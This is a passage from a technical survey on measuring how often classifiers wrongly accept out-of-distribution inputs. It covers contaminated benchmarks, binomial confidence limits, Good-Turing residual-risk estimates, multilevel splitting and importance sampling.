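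*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that better test sets won't solve the underlying problem, which is that a network trained to tell cats from dogs doesn't need to learn what separates either of them from an airplane. In tests of 14 networks trained on ImageNet, scores based on logits had an average FPR95 above 60%.

It also gives evidence that improving detection on one population can worsen it on another. For one ImageNet network, the researchers kept only the 32 directions in its internal features that best separated ImageNet from a test set called ImageNet-OOD. A distance-based detector then did better on ImageNet-OOD but worse on textures and plant photographs. In another experiment, they trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network learned to reject bottles and cans, which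 resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice.

This criticism applies to detectors but not to counts, because we can count how often a network accepts an airplane as a dog even if the network can't detect the error. But some of the paper's own choices of population are open to question. One of its language models labels a sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. The model's FPR95 was above 95% on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from a different source that uses the same three labels. Since SNLI's pairs belong to the model's classes, accepting them is arguably correct.

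Newer benchmarks mostly extend the approach to other settings. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), for example, tests detectors on simulated lunar lander trajectories with nine kinds of anomaly.

### Class members among the negatives

A test set is most misleading when it contains the classes it should exclude. Liu and colleagues report a case of this without identifying it as one. They scored their digit-1 networks by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over thresholds that accept a growing share of the true 1s. The same convolutional network scored between 13.84 and 99.81, depending on the negative examples. They treat this variation as a reason to stop using fixed test sets.

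The lowest score came from QMNIST, probably for the simpler reason that its images included 1s. QMNIST is an extended version of MNIST with the same ten digits, so about a tenth of its images show a 1 unless those are removed, and Liu and colleagues don't say that they removed them.

If the 1s stayed in, a perfect network would accept them as readily as any other 1s, so its FPR95 would be about 0.1 × 95% = 9.5%. Its AUROC would be about 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%, because a 1 labeled as a negative would score higher than a 1 labeled as a positive half the time. The four networks in the paper had FPR95 values from 10.55% to 21.08% and AUROC values from 92.46% to 94.85%. None did better than a perfect network would on this test set, though all had AUROC values above 98.6% on every other test set.

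The precision-recall score falls much further because it depends on how many negatives there are. If the mislabeled 1s outnumber the positives by six to one, even a network that picks out 1s perfectly has a precision of 1/7, or 14%, which is close to the convolutional network's score of 13.84. I inferred all this from the scores, but I find it hard to explain them otherwise.

The argument against fixed test sets is weaker without QMNIST, but it still holds because the convolutional network also did much worse than the multilayer network on EMNIST. Even in EMNIST, though, a handwritten lowercase l can look exactly like a 1.

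Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for the same fault in test sets for ImageNet-1K, the usual 1,000-class version of ImageNet. They inspected 400 random images from each of twelve sets and recorded how many showed an object from one of the 1,000 classes:

| Test set | Share in-distribution | Test set | Share in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 360 open-set classes | 26.9% |
| Species | 57.0% | Textures | 25.6% |
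| SSB-easy | 53.4% | ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | Textures, 43 classes | 20.0% |
| COOD | 38.2% | OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

The sets exclude unclear images. Each set has 400 images, so sampling error is at most about 5 percentage points either way, which is far too small to explain the poor results on the worst sets.

Some of the overlap between Places and ImageNet comes from the labels, since Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet has a class "hay". The rest comes from objects that happen to be in an image, such as an airplane in a photo of the sky. Comparing the lists of class names won't reliably catch either kind.

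The effect on a measured rate is easy to calculate. Let c be the in-distribution share of the test set, T the rate at which the classifier accepts those images, and R its acceptance rate on the true OOD images. The measured rate is

F = cT + (1 − c)R.

On Species, with c = 0.57 and T = 0.95, a classifier that accepted no OOD images would still have a measured rate of 54%. If the measured rate is 70%, solving for R gives about 37%. The correction is rough, because objects in the background are harder to recognize and T may be lower for them.

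Contamination also penalizes better networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A strong network recognizes the pole, which is an ImageNet class, with high confidence, and the benchmark counts a false positive. A weaker network misses the pole and has low confidence, so the benchmark counts a correct rejection. For one strong detector on the Species dataset, more than 85% of the supposed false positives contained an ImageNet object.

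Bitterwolf and colleagues noted that the "striped" class of Textures often shows zebras, which are an ImageNet class. A later paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, reports that logit-based scores do no better than chance on "striped" and takes this as evidence that networks are confident about OOD inputs. Unless the later researchers removed the zebras, some of that confidence was justified.

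Contaminated sets remain in use. OpenOOD v1.5 includes SSB-hard and Textures, and *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) tests on Places and Textures. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a related mistake, in which test designers label a training class as OOD. A document detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on such a class, well below chance, because it correctly scored the class as familiar. After the researchers removed the class from training, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

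Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO, from 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves, which removed the contamination. They picked varied and difficult classes, and they acknowledge that nobody can draw a random sample of the concepts a system might encounter. An acceptance rate on NINCO is therefore a fair way to compare classifiers on those 64 classes, but it is a poor predictor of the rate with any particular camera. The team also made simple synthetic images, some of which imitate a camera failure. Many detectors that did well on natural images did poorly on these.

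### Generators, altered copies and logs

A generative model can produce as many test inputs as an investigator wants, and these look more like real data than random noise does. Liu and colleagues object that the generator has unknown biases, so a low failure rate may only mean that the generator seldom produces the inputs on which the classifier fails. They prefer a sampler that works directly on the classifier, because an investigator can check whether the sampler has converged.

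Low probability under a generative model is also an unreliable sign that an input is OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives an example in which the in-distribution data are normal with mean 0 and the OOD data are normal with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A model that fits the in-distribution data exactly gives low probability to both tails, though the OOD data lie mostly on the right, and its AUROC is 85.5%. If the model's mean is moved far to the left, it fits the data badly, but it now gives lower probability to inputs further to the right, and the AUROC rises to 92.1%.

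Altered copies of real inputs are suited to questions about sensor noise or slight tampering. But most altered copies of a class member still belong to the class, so a count of accepted OOD inputs has to start from OOD originals. The count also depends on how the copies are altered. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to have low confidence on noise, and its FPR95 on fresh noise was 0%. When they searched near each noise image for the point where the network was most confident, the FPR95 was 98.3%. Because the 98.3% describes the worst copy of each image, it can't be used as the acceptance rate for random alterations.

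A count over logged traffic comes closest to what an operator needs to know. Liu and colleagues consider it impractical to label a random sample of internet inputs, because models are not confident about most of them. An operator can avoid much of that work by running the classifier first and labeling only the inputs it accepts. This gives the number of accepted OOD inputs in the log. To calculate the acceptance rate, the operator also needs the total number of OOD inputs, which requires labeling some of the rejected inputs.

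A log can't include an attack that nobody has tried yet, and it becomes outdated when the users or the cameras change. One way to limit the damage is to measure the acceptance rate R_i separately for each kind of OOD input, such as blank frames, corrupted files and unfamiliar objects, and to estimate from the log what share w_i of the OOD inputs each kind makes up. The overall rate is then

R = w_1R_1 + w_2R_2 + … + w_nR_n.

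For kinds of input that are rare in the log, the operator can estimate R_i from test sets or generated images. If the mix of inputs changes later but each kind stays much the same, the operator only has to estimate the weights again.

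## Direct sampling and its confidence limits

With a reference distribution chosen, the simplest way to estimate the acceptance rate R(λ) is to draw inputs from it and count how many the classifier accepts:

1. Fix the threshold λ before looking at any scores.
2. Draw n OOD inputs independently from the reference distribution.
3. Run the classifier on all of them and count the k inputs with z(x) ≥ λ.
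4. Report k/n with an exact binomial confidence interval.

### Reading the interval

The usual exact 95% interval is the Clopper-Pearson interval. For an observed count of k, its upper limit is the rate at which 2.5% of samples would have a count of k or fewer, and its lower limit is the rate at which 2.5% would have a count of k or more. Across repeated samples, the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time.

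Suppose a classifier accepts 10 of 10,000 OOD inputs. The estimated acceptance rate is 0.1%, as in the earlier deployment example, and the 95% confidence interval is 0.048% to 0.184%. For a system that receives 200,000 OOD inputs a day, the forecast is 96 to 368 wrong acceptances daily. A common shortcut, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.038% to 0.162%, which is too low at both ends. If the classifier accepts none of the inputs, the shortcut gives an interval of zero width.

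The exact calculation still works when k = 0. If the true rate is R, the chance of seeing no acceptances in n draws is (1 − R)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

R = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because ln 0.05 is very nearly −3. If the classifier accepts none of 10,000 inputs, the rate could still be 0.03%, or 60 wrong acceptances a day. This limit puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval puts 2.5% there and has an upper limit of about 3.7/n, so a report should state which one it uses.

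Webb and colleagues saw no violations of 8 safety properties when they tested them on ten billion random inputs. The upper confidence limit on each violation rate is therefore about 3 × 10^−10, rather than zero.

### How many inputs a rare event needs

The standard error of k/n is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. Dividing by p gives the relative standard error ε, which for small p is about 1/√(np). Solving for n gives

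n ≈ 1/(pε²).

Since np is the expected number of acceptances, a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 acceptances, however rare they are. For large ImageNet networks on a single graphics processor, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, report an average of 0.003 seconds per sample. At that speed, the costs are:

| True rate | Inputs needed for a 10% standard error | Computing time |
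|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 10^5 | 5 minutes |
| 10^−6 | 10^8 | 3.5 days |
| 10^−9 | 10^11 | 9.5 years |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws. Showing that a rate is below some limit takes fewer draws than measuring it. Three million draws without an acceptance show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10^−6, whereas measuring a rate of 10^−6 with a standard error of 10% of its value takes a hundred million. For much lower rates, investigators use splitting and importance sampling, which produce rare inputs more often and correct the estimate accordingly.

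### A hundred million random images

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, directly sampled a small input space. They shrank the MNIST digits to 9 by 9 pixels, made every pixel black or white, and trained a small convolutional network on the result. There are 2^81 such images, or about 2.4 × 10^24, which is too many to classify. They therefore drew 2^27 (about 134 million) uniformly at random and kept the five images for each digit that the network classified with the highest confidence.

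These images were noisy, but Pearce and colleagues report that all of them contained features reminiscent of the training digits. This fits their argument that a deep network filters its input, passing the features that distinguish its classes and weakening everything else. If so, the random inputs that score highest should look somewhat like the classes.

The result helps balance the evidence from the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues, which an optimizer had pushed to extremes. But the people who judged whether the images resembled digits knew which digit to look for, and the sample covered only one image in 2^54. The noise in the images also reveals little about the network, because a sample of this size was very unlikely to contain a clean digit. For any given image, there are 88,642 images that differ from it by at most three pixels. The chance that any of the 134 million draws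 fell that close to any of the 60,000 MNIST training images was about 3 in 10 million. The network may well be more confident about clean digits, or about some kind of static that the sample also missed, than about anything in the sample.

The experiment was about what confident images look like, but the same draws can supply an acceptance rate for any threshold. Suppose that none of them had reached λ. The 95% upper limit on the rate would be 3/2^27, or about 2 × 10^−8. Multiplying by the size of the input space gives

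(3/2^27) × 2^81 = 3 × 2^54 ≈ 5 × 10^16

images that the classifier might still accept. Someone viewing one a second would need 1.7 billion years to see them all. A tiny rate and an enormous count are therefore compatible, even for images this small. For 28 by 28 grayscale images, the same sample would reduce the upper limit on the count only from e^4347 to about e^4330.

Acceptances are hard to find by direct sampling, but a handful is enough to give the order of magnitude of the count N(λ). With 10 acceptances, the upper end of the interval is about four times the lower end, so the natural logarithm of N(λ) is known to within a range of 1.4.

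### Comparing two models on the same inputs

To compare two classifiers, the investigator should run both on the same sample. If classifier A accepts 110 of 100,000 OOD inputs and classifier B accepts 90 of a separate 100,000, the difference of 20 has a standard error of √(110 + 90), or about 14, and could easily be due to chance.

Now suppose both classifiers were tested on the same sample and had 85 accepted inputs in common. Then A alone accepted 25 and B alone accepted 5. Only these 30 inputs help compare their rates, because the classifiers treated all the others alike. If their true rates were equal, each of the 30 would be as likely to come from A as from B. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would then occur about once in 3,000 samples, so A almost certainly has the higher rate on this population. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test.

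Testing both classifiers on the same sample helps because some inputs are likely to fool both, and separate samples could contain different numbers of those inputs by chance. If the classifiers fail on unrelated inputs, this pairing helps little, but it still avoids collecting a second sample.

### Samples that are smaller than they look

The binomial calculation assumes independent draws. Suppose an operator tests 10,000 video frames from 100 clips, and the classifier accepts none. Neighboring frames are nearly identical, so a classifier that rejects one will usually reject the rest of the clip. It is therefore safer to count each clip as one draw, which gives an upper limit of about 3%. Treating the frames as independent would give 0.03%.

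The loss is smaller if frames within a clip differ. If each clip has m frames and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two frames from the same clip, then n frames are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the 10,000 frames are worth 198. Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces them to about 1,700. Photographs from one website, or texts that one template produced, cause the same problem. If the investigator can't estimate ρ, as is the case when there are no acceptances, counting clips instead of frames avoids the question.

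### Thresholds chosen after the fact

The procedure fixes λ in advance because a threshold fitted to the sample tends to look better on that sample than on new inputs. The size of the difference depends on how much freedom the fitting had. Setting one threshold just above the highest score in the sample guarantees k = 0, but it distorts the result surprisingly little. The true acceptance rate at that threshold averages 1/(n + 1) and exceeds 3/n only 5% of the time, which is the error rate expected of a 95% confidence limit.

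The limit is no longer valid when the same method sets a separate threshold for each of ten classes. A new input is then accepted if it scores higher than every sampled input that the classifier put in the same class. Of the n + 1 inputs, including the new one, ten have the highest score in their class, and each input is equally likely to be one of them, so the new input is accepted with probability 10/(n + 1). The average true rate is thus more than three times the reported limit of 3/n, and the limit holds only about 0.1% of the time. Retraining the network until it rejects the whole sample gives far more freedom to fit the sample than ten thresholds do. Setting the thresholds on one part of the sample and measuring the rate on another avoids the problem.

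A related problem is that testing many thresholds or populations at once raises the chance that at least one limit is wrong. If an investigator computes 95% limits for 20 unrelated populations, that chance can be as high as 64%. Dividing the permitted error probability by the number of limits fixes this. For 20 populations, each limit is allowed an error probability of 0.25%, and the zero-acceptance limit rises from 3/n to 6/n. The increase stays modest with more tests because the limit grows only with the logarithm of their number.

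### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Sometimes an operator only needs to know whether the acceptance rate is below a limit θ. Sequential tests allow the operator to stop sampling early while keeping the overall error rate within 5%. Repeatedly checking an ordinary 95% confidence interval and stopping the first time it falls below θ raises the overall error rate above 5%, because each check is another chance to be wrong.

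Baluta and colleagues built PROVERO, which tests whether a neural network's true rate is at most a limit θ. The user chooses θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. If the true rate is at most θ, PROVERO returns yes with probability at least 1 − δ. If the rate is above θ + η, it returns no, also with probability at least 1 − δ. For rates in between, it may return either. The method needs only independent samples and the classifier's outputs, so it works without access to the network's internals.

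PROVERO saves samples by asking easier questions first. Its basic step takes two rates, θ₁ < θ₂, and decides whether the true rate is below θ₁ or above θ₂, using

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ)

samples. Take θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. Separating 0.1 from 0.101 directly would take about 4.6 million samples by this formula, but separating 0.15 from 0.25 takes fewer than 900. If the rate turns out to be above 0.25, it is also above 0.101, and the test can stop. PROVERO therefore starts with wide gaps on both sides of θ and halves them until one gives a clear result. With these settings it might need about 19 steps, so each step gets only a nineteenth of the permitted error, and the total stays within δ.

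For a true rate of 0.3, Baluta and colleagues report that PROVERO returned an answer after 4,246 samples, while estimating the rate to the required precision would take more than 55 million. This comparison somewhat overstates PROVERO's advantage, because the 55 million comes from the Chernoff bound, a general inequality that is loose here. An ordinary binomial calculation would require at most 7 million samples, which is still over a thousand times as many as PROVERO used.

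The same looseness makes PROVERO use more samples than necessary when the limit is low and the tolerance is tight. With θ and η both at 0.1%, it used about 658,000 samples per image on average for VGG16, an ImageNet network. A binomial test of fixed size can separate 0.1% from 0.2% with about 33,000 samples and a 1% chance of error either way. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, updates the odds between the two rates after every draw and stops once they favor one rate strongly enough. It would need about 15,000 samples on average if the true rate were 0.1%.

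Baluta and colleagues applied PROVERO to altered copies of real images. For each image, they looked for the largest alteration size at which no more than about 1 in 1,000 random copies changed the network's prediction. The correlation between this size and the smallest alteration that a standard gradient attack needed averaged 0.86 across 38 networks, and ranged from 0.58 to 0.98 for individual networks. This fits the link that Ford and colleagues found between error rates in noise and the distance to the nearest error. To use the test for OOD inputs, the operator replaces "the prediction changes" with "z(x) ≥ λ" and draws from the reference distribution.

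### Kinds of failure that the sample missed

An acceptance rate treats all accepted inputs alike, but an operator may also want to know whether the sample has revealed every kind of failure. Suppose the 10 acceptances in 10,000 draws consist of 4 blank frames, 3 barcodes, a spider web, a tire track and a page of sheet music. Three kinds occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next input will be an acceptance of an unseen kind is

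f₁/n = 3/10,000 = 0.03%,

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

The estimate works because an input's kind is missing from the other n − 1 inputs only if it occurs once in the whole sample. This is true of f₁ of the inputs, so a share f₁/n of them belong to kinds not found among the others. In the example, about 30% of the acceptance rate, or 60 of the 200 wrong acceptances a day, comes from kinds that nobody has seen yet. With only three singletons the estimate is rough, and if f₁ is 0 it gives zero, which is no more credible than a rate of zero when k = 0.

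*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the estimate to fuzzing, the testing of software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. The kinds here are paths through the program's code, which the testing tool records for every input. Böhme ran a fuzzer named AFL on a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found no crashes, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the probability of a new path on the next input was about 7 × 10^−6. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the probability had fallen to about 8 × 10^−7. Any input that crashes the program must take a path not yet seen, so Böhme treats the probability of a new path as an upper bound on the residual risk, the probability that the next input reveals an error.

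If the 63.6 million inputs had been independent draws, none of which caused a crash, the zero-failure limit of 3/n would put the crash rate below 5 × 10^−8, less than a hundredth of the Good-Turing figure. Good-Turing is more useful for measuring how much of the program's behavior remains unexplored, which the 3/n limit can't do.

Applying the estimate to a classifier takes more judgment, because no tool sorts accepted images into kinds. If the person sorting them counts every image as its own kind, f₁ equals k and the estimate equals the acceptance rate. If they put all the images in one kind, the estimate is zero. The sorting rule, like the threshold, therefore has to be fixed in advance.

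An input can also show several kinds at once. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) describe a hypothetical program whose first run reaches 23 pieces of code. After that one run, all 23 are singletons, so the Good-Turing formula gives a "probability" of 23. They instead count the inputs that contain at least one singleton, which reduced the median error to a fifth on eight real programs. With the same correction, an accepted image that is both blurred and striped counts once.

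### Why the estimate fails for adversarial search

Good-Turing assumes that each kind keeps the same probability throughout the sampling. AFL breaks this assumption because it keeps inputs that reach new code and mutates them further, much as the evolutionary search of Nguyen and colleagues keeps its highest-scoring images. Böhme found in 2018 that the estimates were still reasonably accurate, but Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz concluded in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that estimators designed for unguided sampling substantially underestimate the true risk of a guided campaign. The probability of finding a particular error rises as the search adapts, so an estimate based on earlier failures to find that error is too low. An engineer who relied on the estimate might stop a campaign that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the acceptable risk.

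The existing corrections are crude. In guided tests of the same eight programs, Lee and Böhme found that one earlier estimator was too low by a factor of at least 100 every time. Two others, including their own, were too high by average factors of about 70 and 33. Overestimates are safer because they lead to too much testing rather than too little.

An adversarial search on a classifier fits the assumption even less well. Once it finds a striped pattern that the classifier accepts, its next thousand finds will mostly be variations on those stripes. The number of singletons then drops to zero, so the estimate implies that no other kinds remain, even though the search has only stopped sampling elsewhere. Even a correct estimate would describe only the search's next output, so it wouldn't help to estimate R(λ).

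Part of the method still applies when the search is restarted independently. The investigator runs the search many times with the same settings, each from a new random starting image, and counts each run as one draw. The share of runs that find a kind of input no other run found estimates the chance that another run would find a new kind, which helps in deciding when to stop searching.

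## Estimating rates too small for direct sampling

Direct sampling needs about 1.1 × 10^11 draws to measure an acceptance rate of 10^−10 with a relative standard error of 30%, because that precision requires about eleven acceptances. Three families of methods need far fewer draws. Multilevel splitting raises the threshold in stages, importance sampling draws from a distribution that favors acceptances, and extrapolation infers the rate from the scores of ordinary inputs. All three rely on assumptions about inputs that the sample doesn't contain. If an assumption is wrong, the estimate can look stable and precise but be far from the true rate.

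### Multilevel splitting

The method goes back to a 1951 paper on particle transmission, and Webb and colleagues adapted a modern version of it to neural networks. For acceptances, it works as follows:

1. Draw N inputs from the reference distribution and compute their scores.
2. Find the level L_1 that the top tenth of the scores reach, and discard the other inputs.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
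4. Change each copy in many small random steps, undoing any step that takes its score below L_1.
5. Find the level L_2 that the top tenth of the new scores reach, and repeat until the level reaches λ.
6. Multiply the shares of inputs that passed each level.

The product estimates the acceptance rate because

R(λ) = P(z ≥ L_1) × P(z ≥ L_2 | z ≥ L_1) × … × P(z ≥ λ | z ≥ L_(K−1)),

where K is the number of stages. Each factor is large enough to measure with a modest sample.

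With ten stages, each with a share of 0.1 and 1,000 samples, the estimated rate is 0.1^10, or 10^−10. If the N samples in a stage are independent, the relative variance of its share p is (1 − p)/(pN), which is 0.009 here. The relative variances of the ten stages add up to about 0.09, so the relative error of the estimated rate is the square root of that, or about 30%.

The random steps take most of the computing time. With 1,000 steps per copy, nine rounds of changes require 9 million runs of the classifier. At 0.003 seconds per run, that is 7.5 hours, compared with more than nine years for 10^11 direct draws.

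Passing half the inputs at each stage instead of a tenth would reduce the ideal error to 18%, but it would take 34 stages instead of ten. Webb and colleagues found that passing a high share also introduced a bias for rare events, and they settled on a tenth.

The random steps must preserve the reference distribution. If all images are equally likely, any small symmetric change that keeps the pixels in range works. Otherwise the usual choice is the Metropolis-Hastings rule, which accepts a proposed step from x to x′ with probability min(1, p(x′)/p(x)) if the reverse step is equally likely to be proposed. This requires knowing the relative probability of the two inputs, which is possible for noise or for the random numbers fed to an image generator, but not for a folder of photographs or a traffic log.

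The levels should be set in logits rather than confidences. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, confidence rounds to exactly 1 when the logit exceeds about 17, so the procedure can no longer rank the inputs. Rounding also produces ties at lower logits, which interfere with choosing the levels.

### How well splitting agreed with other methods

Webb and colleagues tested a collision-detection network small enough, with only six inputs, for a formal verifier to decide whether each of its 500 safety properties held. Splitting, with 10,000 samples per stage and 1,000 steps per sample, agreed with the verifier on all 500. It returned zero for the 328 properties that the network never violates, but this is weak evidence that splitting is accurate, because direct sampling also returned zero for all 328, as would any method that rarely finds violations.

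The positive rates are better evidence, because the splitting and direct estimates agreed closely where violations were common enough for ten billion direct draws to measure. A typical splitting run took 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for direct sampling. But the researchers studied bias in detail only for rates above about 3 × 10^−7, and they had no independent figure to compare with for the 8 properties where direct sampling found no violations.

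They also ran splitting on larger MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, to estimate how often a random alteration of an image changes the prediction. The estimated rate fell smoothly as the permitted alteration shrank, and it matched direct sampling wherever the rate was large enough for direct sampling to measure. Splitting needed more random steps for similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, whose images have about four times as many input values as MNIST images.

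The largest network, trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, had about 2 million parameters. Memory limits allowed only 300 samples at a time for this network. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, while a direct estimate from 5 million draws took about an hour. With 300 samples, the ideal error for a rate of 10^−10 is about 55%, which is acceptable for estimating the order of magnitude but too large for ranking two similar networks.

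If no input can reach the threshold, splitting never finishes, because the levels keep rising without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. For the MNIST network they tracked during training, the minimum was e^−250, or about 10^−109. Reaching a rate that small takes about 109 stages, so with 10,000 samples per stage the ideal error is only about 31%.

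For the same network, they compared the share of test images whose estimated rate fell below this minimum with the share that another method could prove safe. A proof covers every alteration but may fail for a safe image, so the proven share is a lower limit on the true share of safe images. The share found by splitting is an upper limit, because images below the minimum may still have rarer violations.

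Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) later turned splitting into a test of whether the failure probability is below a critical level, with guarantees that hold for a finite number of samples, in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*. In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, the same researchers used the network's gradients as well, which earlier methods had ignored.

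### A separate pocket of accepted inputs

Splitting works well when scores rise gradually toward the accepted inputs, so that samples from one level can reach the next. It can miss a pocket of accepted inputs surrounded by low-scoring inputs.

Suppose a classifier accepts two groups of inputs. Scores rise gradually toward group A, which has a probability of 10^−10. Group B is a hundred times as likely, at 10^−8, but the inputs around it have ordinary scores. The true rate is about 10^−8. A run with 1,000 initial draws has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including a member of B. If it includes none, the first level excludes the ordinary-scoring inputs around B, and the small random steps can't cross that region to reach B. The run moves toward A and returns 10^−10, a hundredth of the true rate.

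Repeating the run gives 10^−10 again, with the expected spread of about 30%. In the rare run that starts with a member of B, its copies multiply tenfold at each stage and fill the whole sample by the third stage, so the run returns 10^−3, which is 100,000 times too high. The average over a very large number of runs would be correct, but an investigator with even a thousand runs will almost certainly report 10^−10.

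Webb and colleagues mention that their method may miss failures whose probability is below the chosen minimum. It can also miss a much more probable pocket of failures if no path of rising scores leads to it.

Other problems do leave signs. If the procedure undoes nearly every random step, the copies stay close together and the sample is smaller than it looks. If it undoes almost none, the steps may be too small to move the copies far. Webb and colleagues adjusted the step size so that the procedure kept about 23% of the steps. The copies have also not spread out enough if the estimate changes when each copy gets more steps, or if repeated runs vary by much more than the ideal error.

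### Importance sampling

Importance sampling replaces the reference distribution p with another distribution q, under which the classifier accepts inputs more often, and corrects for the change with weights:

1. Choose q so that it covers every input the classifier might accept.
2. Draw n inputs from q and run the classifier on them.
3. Give each accepted input the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and each rejected input a weight of zero.
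4. Average the n weights.

The average estimates the acceptance rate because

R(λ) = E_p[1{z(x) ≥ λ}] = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) · 1{z(x) ≥ λ}],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An input that q makes a thousand times more likely counts for a thousandth.

Sampling near the accepted region can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. Suppose the reference distribution is an image of static plus Gaussian noise, and the boundary of the accepted region is flat and 5 standard deviations from that image. Ford and colleagues' formula then gives an acceptance rate of Φ(−5), or about 3 × 10^−7. If the investigator centers the noise on the nearest accepted image instead, about half of the draws are accepted, and 1,000 draws give a relative error of 7.5%. Direct sampling would need about 600 million draws for the same precision.

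If q leaves out a region that the classifier accepts, the estimate will be too low. Suppose that, under the reference distribution, the striped patterns a classifier accepts have a total probability of 10^−6 and the checkered patterns it accepts have a total probability of 4 × 10^−6, so the true rate is 5 × 10^−6. An investigator who knows only about the stripes draws 10,000 inputs from a family of striped patterns with a total probability of 2 × 10^−6. The classifier accepts half of them, so the estimate is 10^−6, with a relative standard error of 1%. This is a fifth of the true rate, and more draws from the same family would reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate.

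A common safeguard is to take half of the draws from the reference distribution itself. Here, those 5,000 draws would include a checkered acceptance in only about 2% of runs. The other 98% of runs still return about 10^−6. A run that does include one gives it a weight of 2, which raises the estimate to 2 × 10^−4, or 40 times the true rate. In regions where q has almost no probability, this safeguard is only as good as direct sampling with 5,000 draws.

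The standard warning sign for importance sampling is a low effective sample size,

n_eff = (w_1 + w_2 + …)² / (w_1² + w_2² + …),

which is small when a few draws carry most of the weight. In a run with only striped acceptances, n_eff is about 2,500, which looks excellent. In a run with one checkered acceptance, it is about 1. The alarm therefore goes off only in the runs that have found the missing region.

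Webb and colleagues chose splitting partly because importance sampling works poorly on high-dimensional inputs. Suppose p is Gaussian noise on 784 pixels, and q shifts every pixel by a tenth of a standard deviation in directions that don't affect the classifier. The weights then vary so much that 10,000 draws from q have an effective sample size of about 4. A shift toward the accepted inputs can reduce the estimate's variance overall, but every unnecessary shift increases it.

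### Deciding where to draw the samples

One way to avoid leaving out a region is to derive q from a proof. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, propose this for a different property. They call a network probabilistically robust if, for two random inputs x and x′ that lie close together,

P(‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖) ≥ 1 − ε,

where f is the network's output, k limits how fast the output may change and ε is the permitted failure probability. Their algorithm uses abstract interpretation, a technique from programming-language theory that calculates with whole sets of inputs at once. It works backward from the forbidden outputs to a collection of polyhedra that is certain to contain every violating pair. The algorithm then samples inside each polyhedron and adds up the weighted violations.

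For OOD inputs, the forbidden event would be z(x) ≥ λ. Suppose the polyhedra have a total probability of 10^−4 under the reference distribution, and the classifier accepts none of 10,000 inputs drawn from them in proportion to that distribution. The 95% upper limit on the rate is then 3 × 10^−4 × 10^−4 = 3 × 10^−8. An undetected pocket of accepted inputs can't invalidate this limit, because every accepted input lies inside the polyhedra. The method needs fewer samples when the polyhedra are tighter, and it is no better than direct sampling if they cover most of the input space.

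Mangal and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how tight the polyhedra would be for a realistic network. As written, their algorithm also compares the estimated violation probability with ε without allowing for sampling error.

*Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses adversarial attacks to find vulnerable regions of the input space, then directs the sampling there. It compares this method with classical reliability engineering methods, including the first-order reliability method, which finds the most probable failure point and treats the boundary there as flat. For Gaussian noise, this approximation gives the formula Φ(−d/σ) again. If the boundary is curved, sampling around that point can correct the estimate.

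Tit and Furon acknowledge that their method depends on the attack working and can't handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs. If the attack finds only stripes, the estimate will leave out the checkered patterns.

According to *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (2026), researchers have repeatedly questioned whether attacks are a good proxy for safety when there is no adversary. This concern matters less here, because the attack only determines where most of the draws go, and the importance weights correct the estimate to match the reference distribution.

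### Extrapolating from ordinary scores

Both splitting and importance sampling need to find accepted inputs before they can return a positive rate. Extrapolation doesn't:

1. Draw a modest number of inputs from the reference distribution and record their scores.
2. Fit a curve to the distribution of the scores, or only to its upper end.
3. Read off the probability that the curve gives to scores above λ.

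For example, if the upper tail is exponential, ln P(z ≥ t) = b − at, and the data determine a and b.

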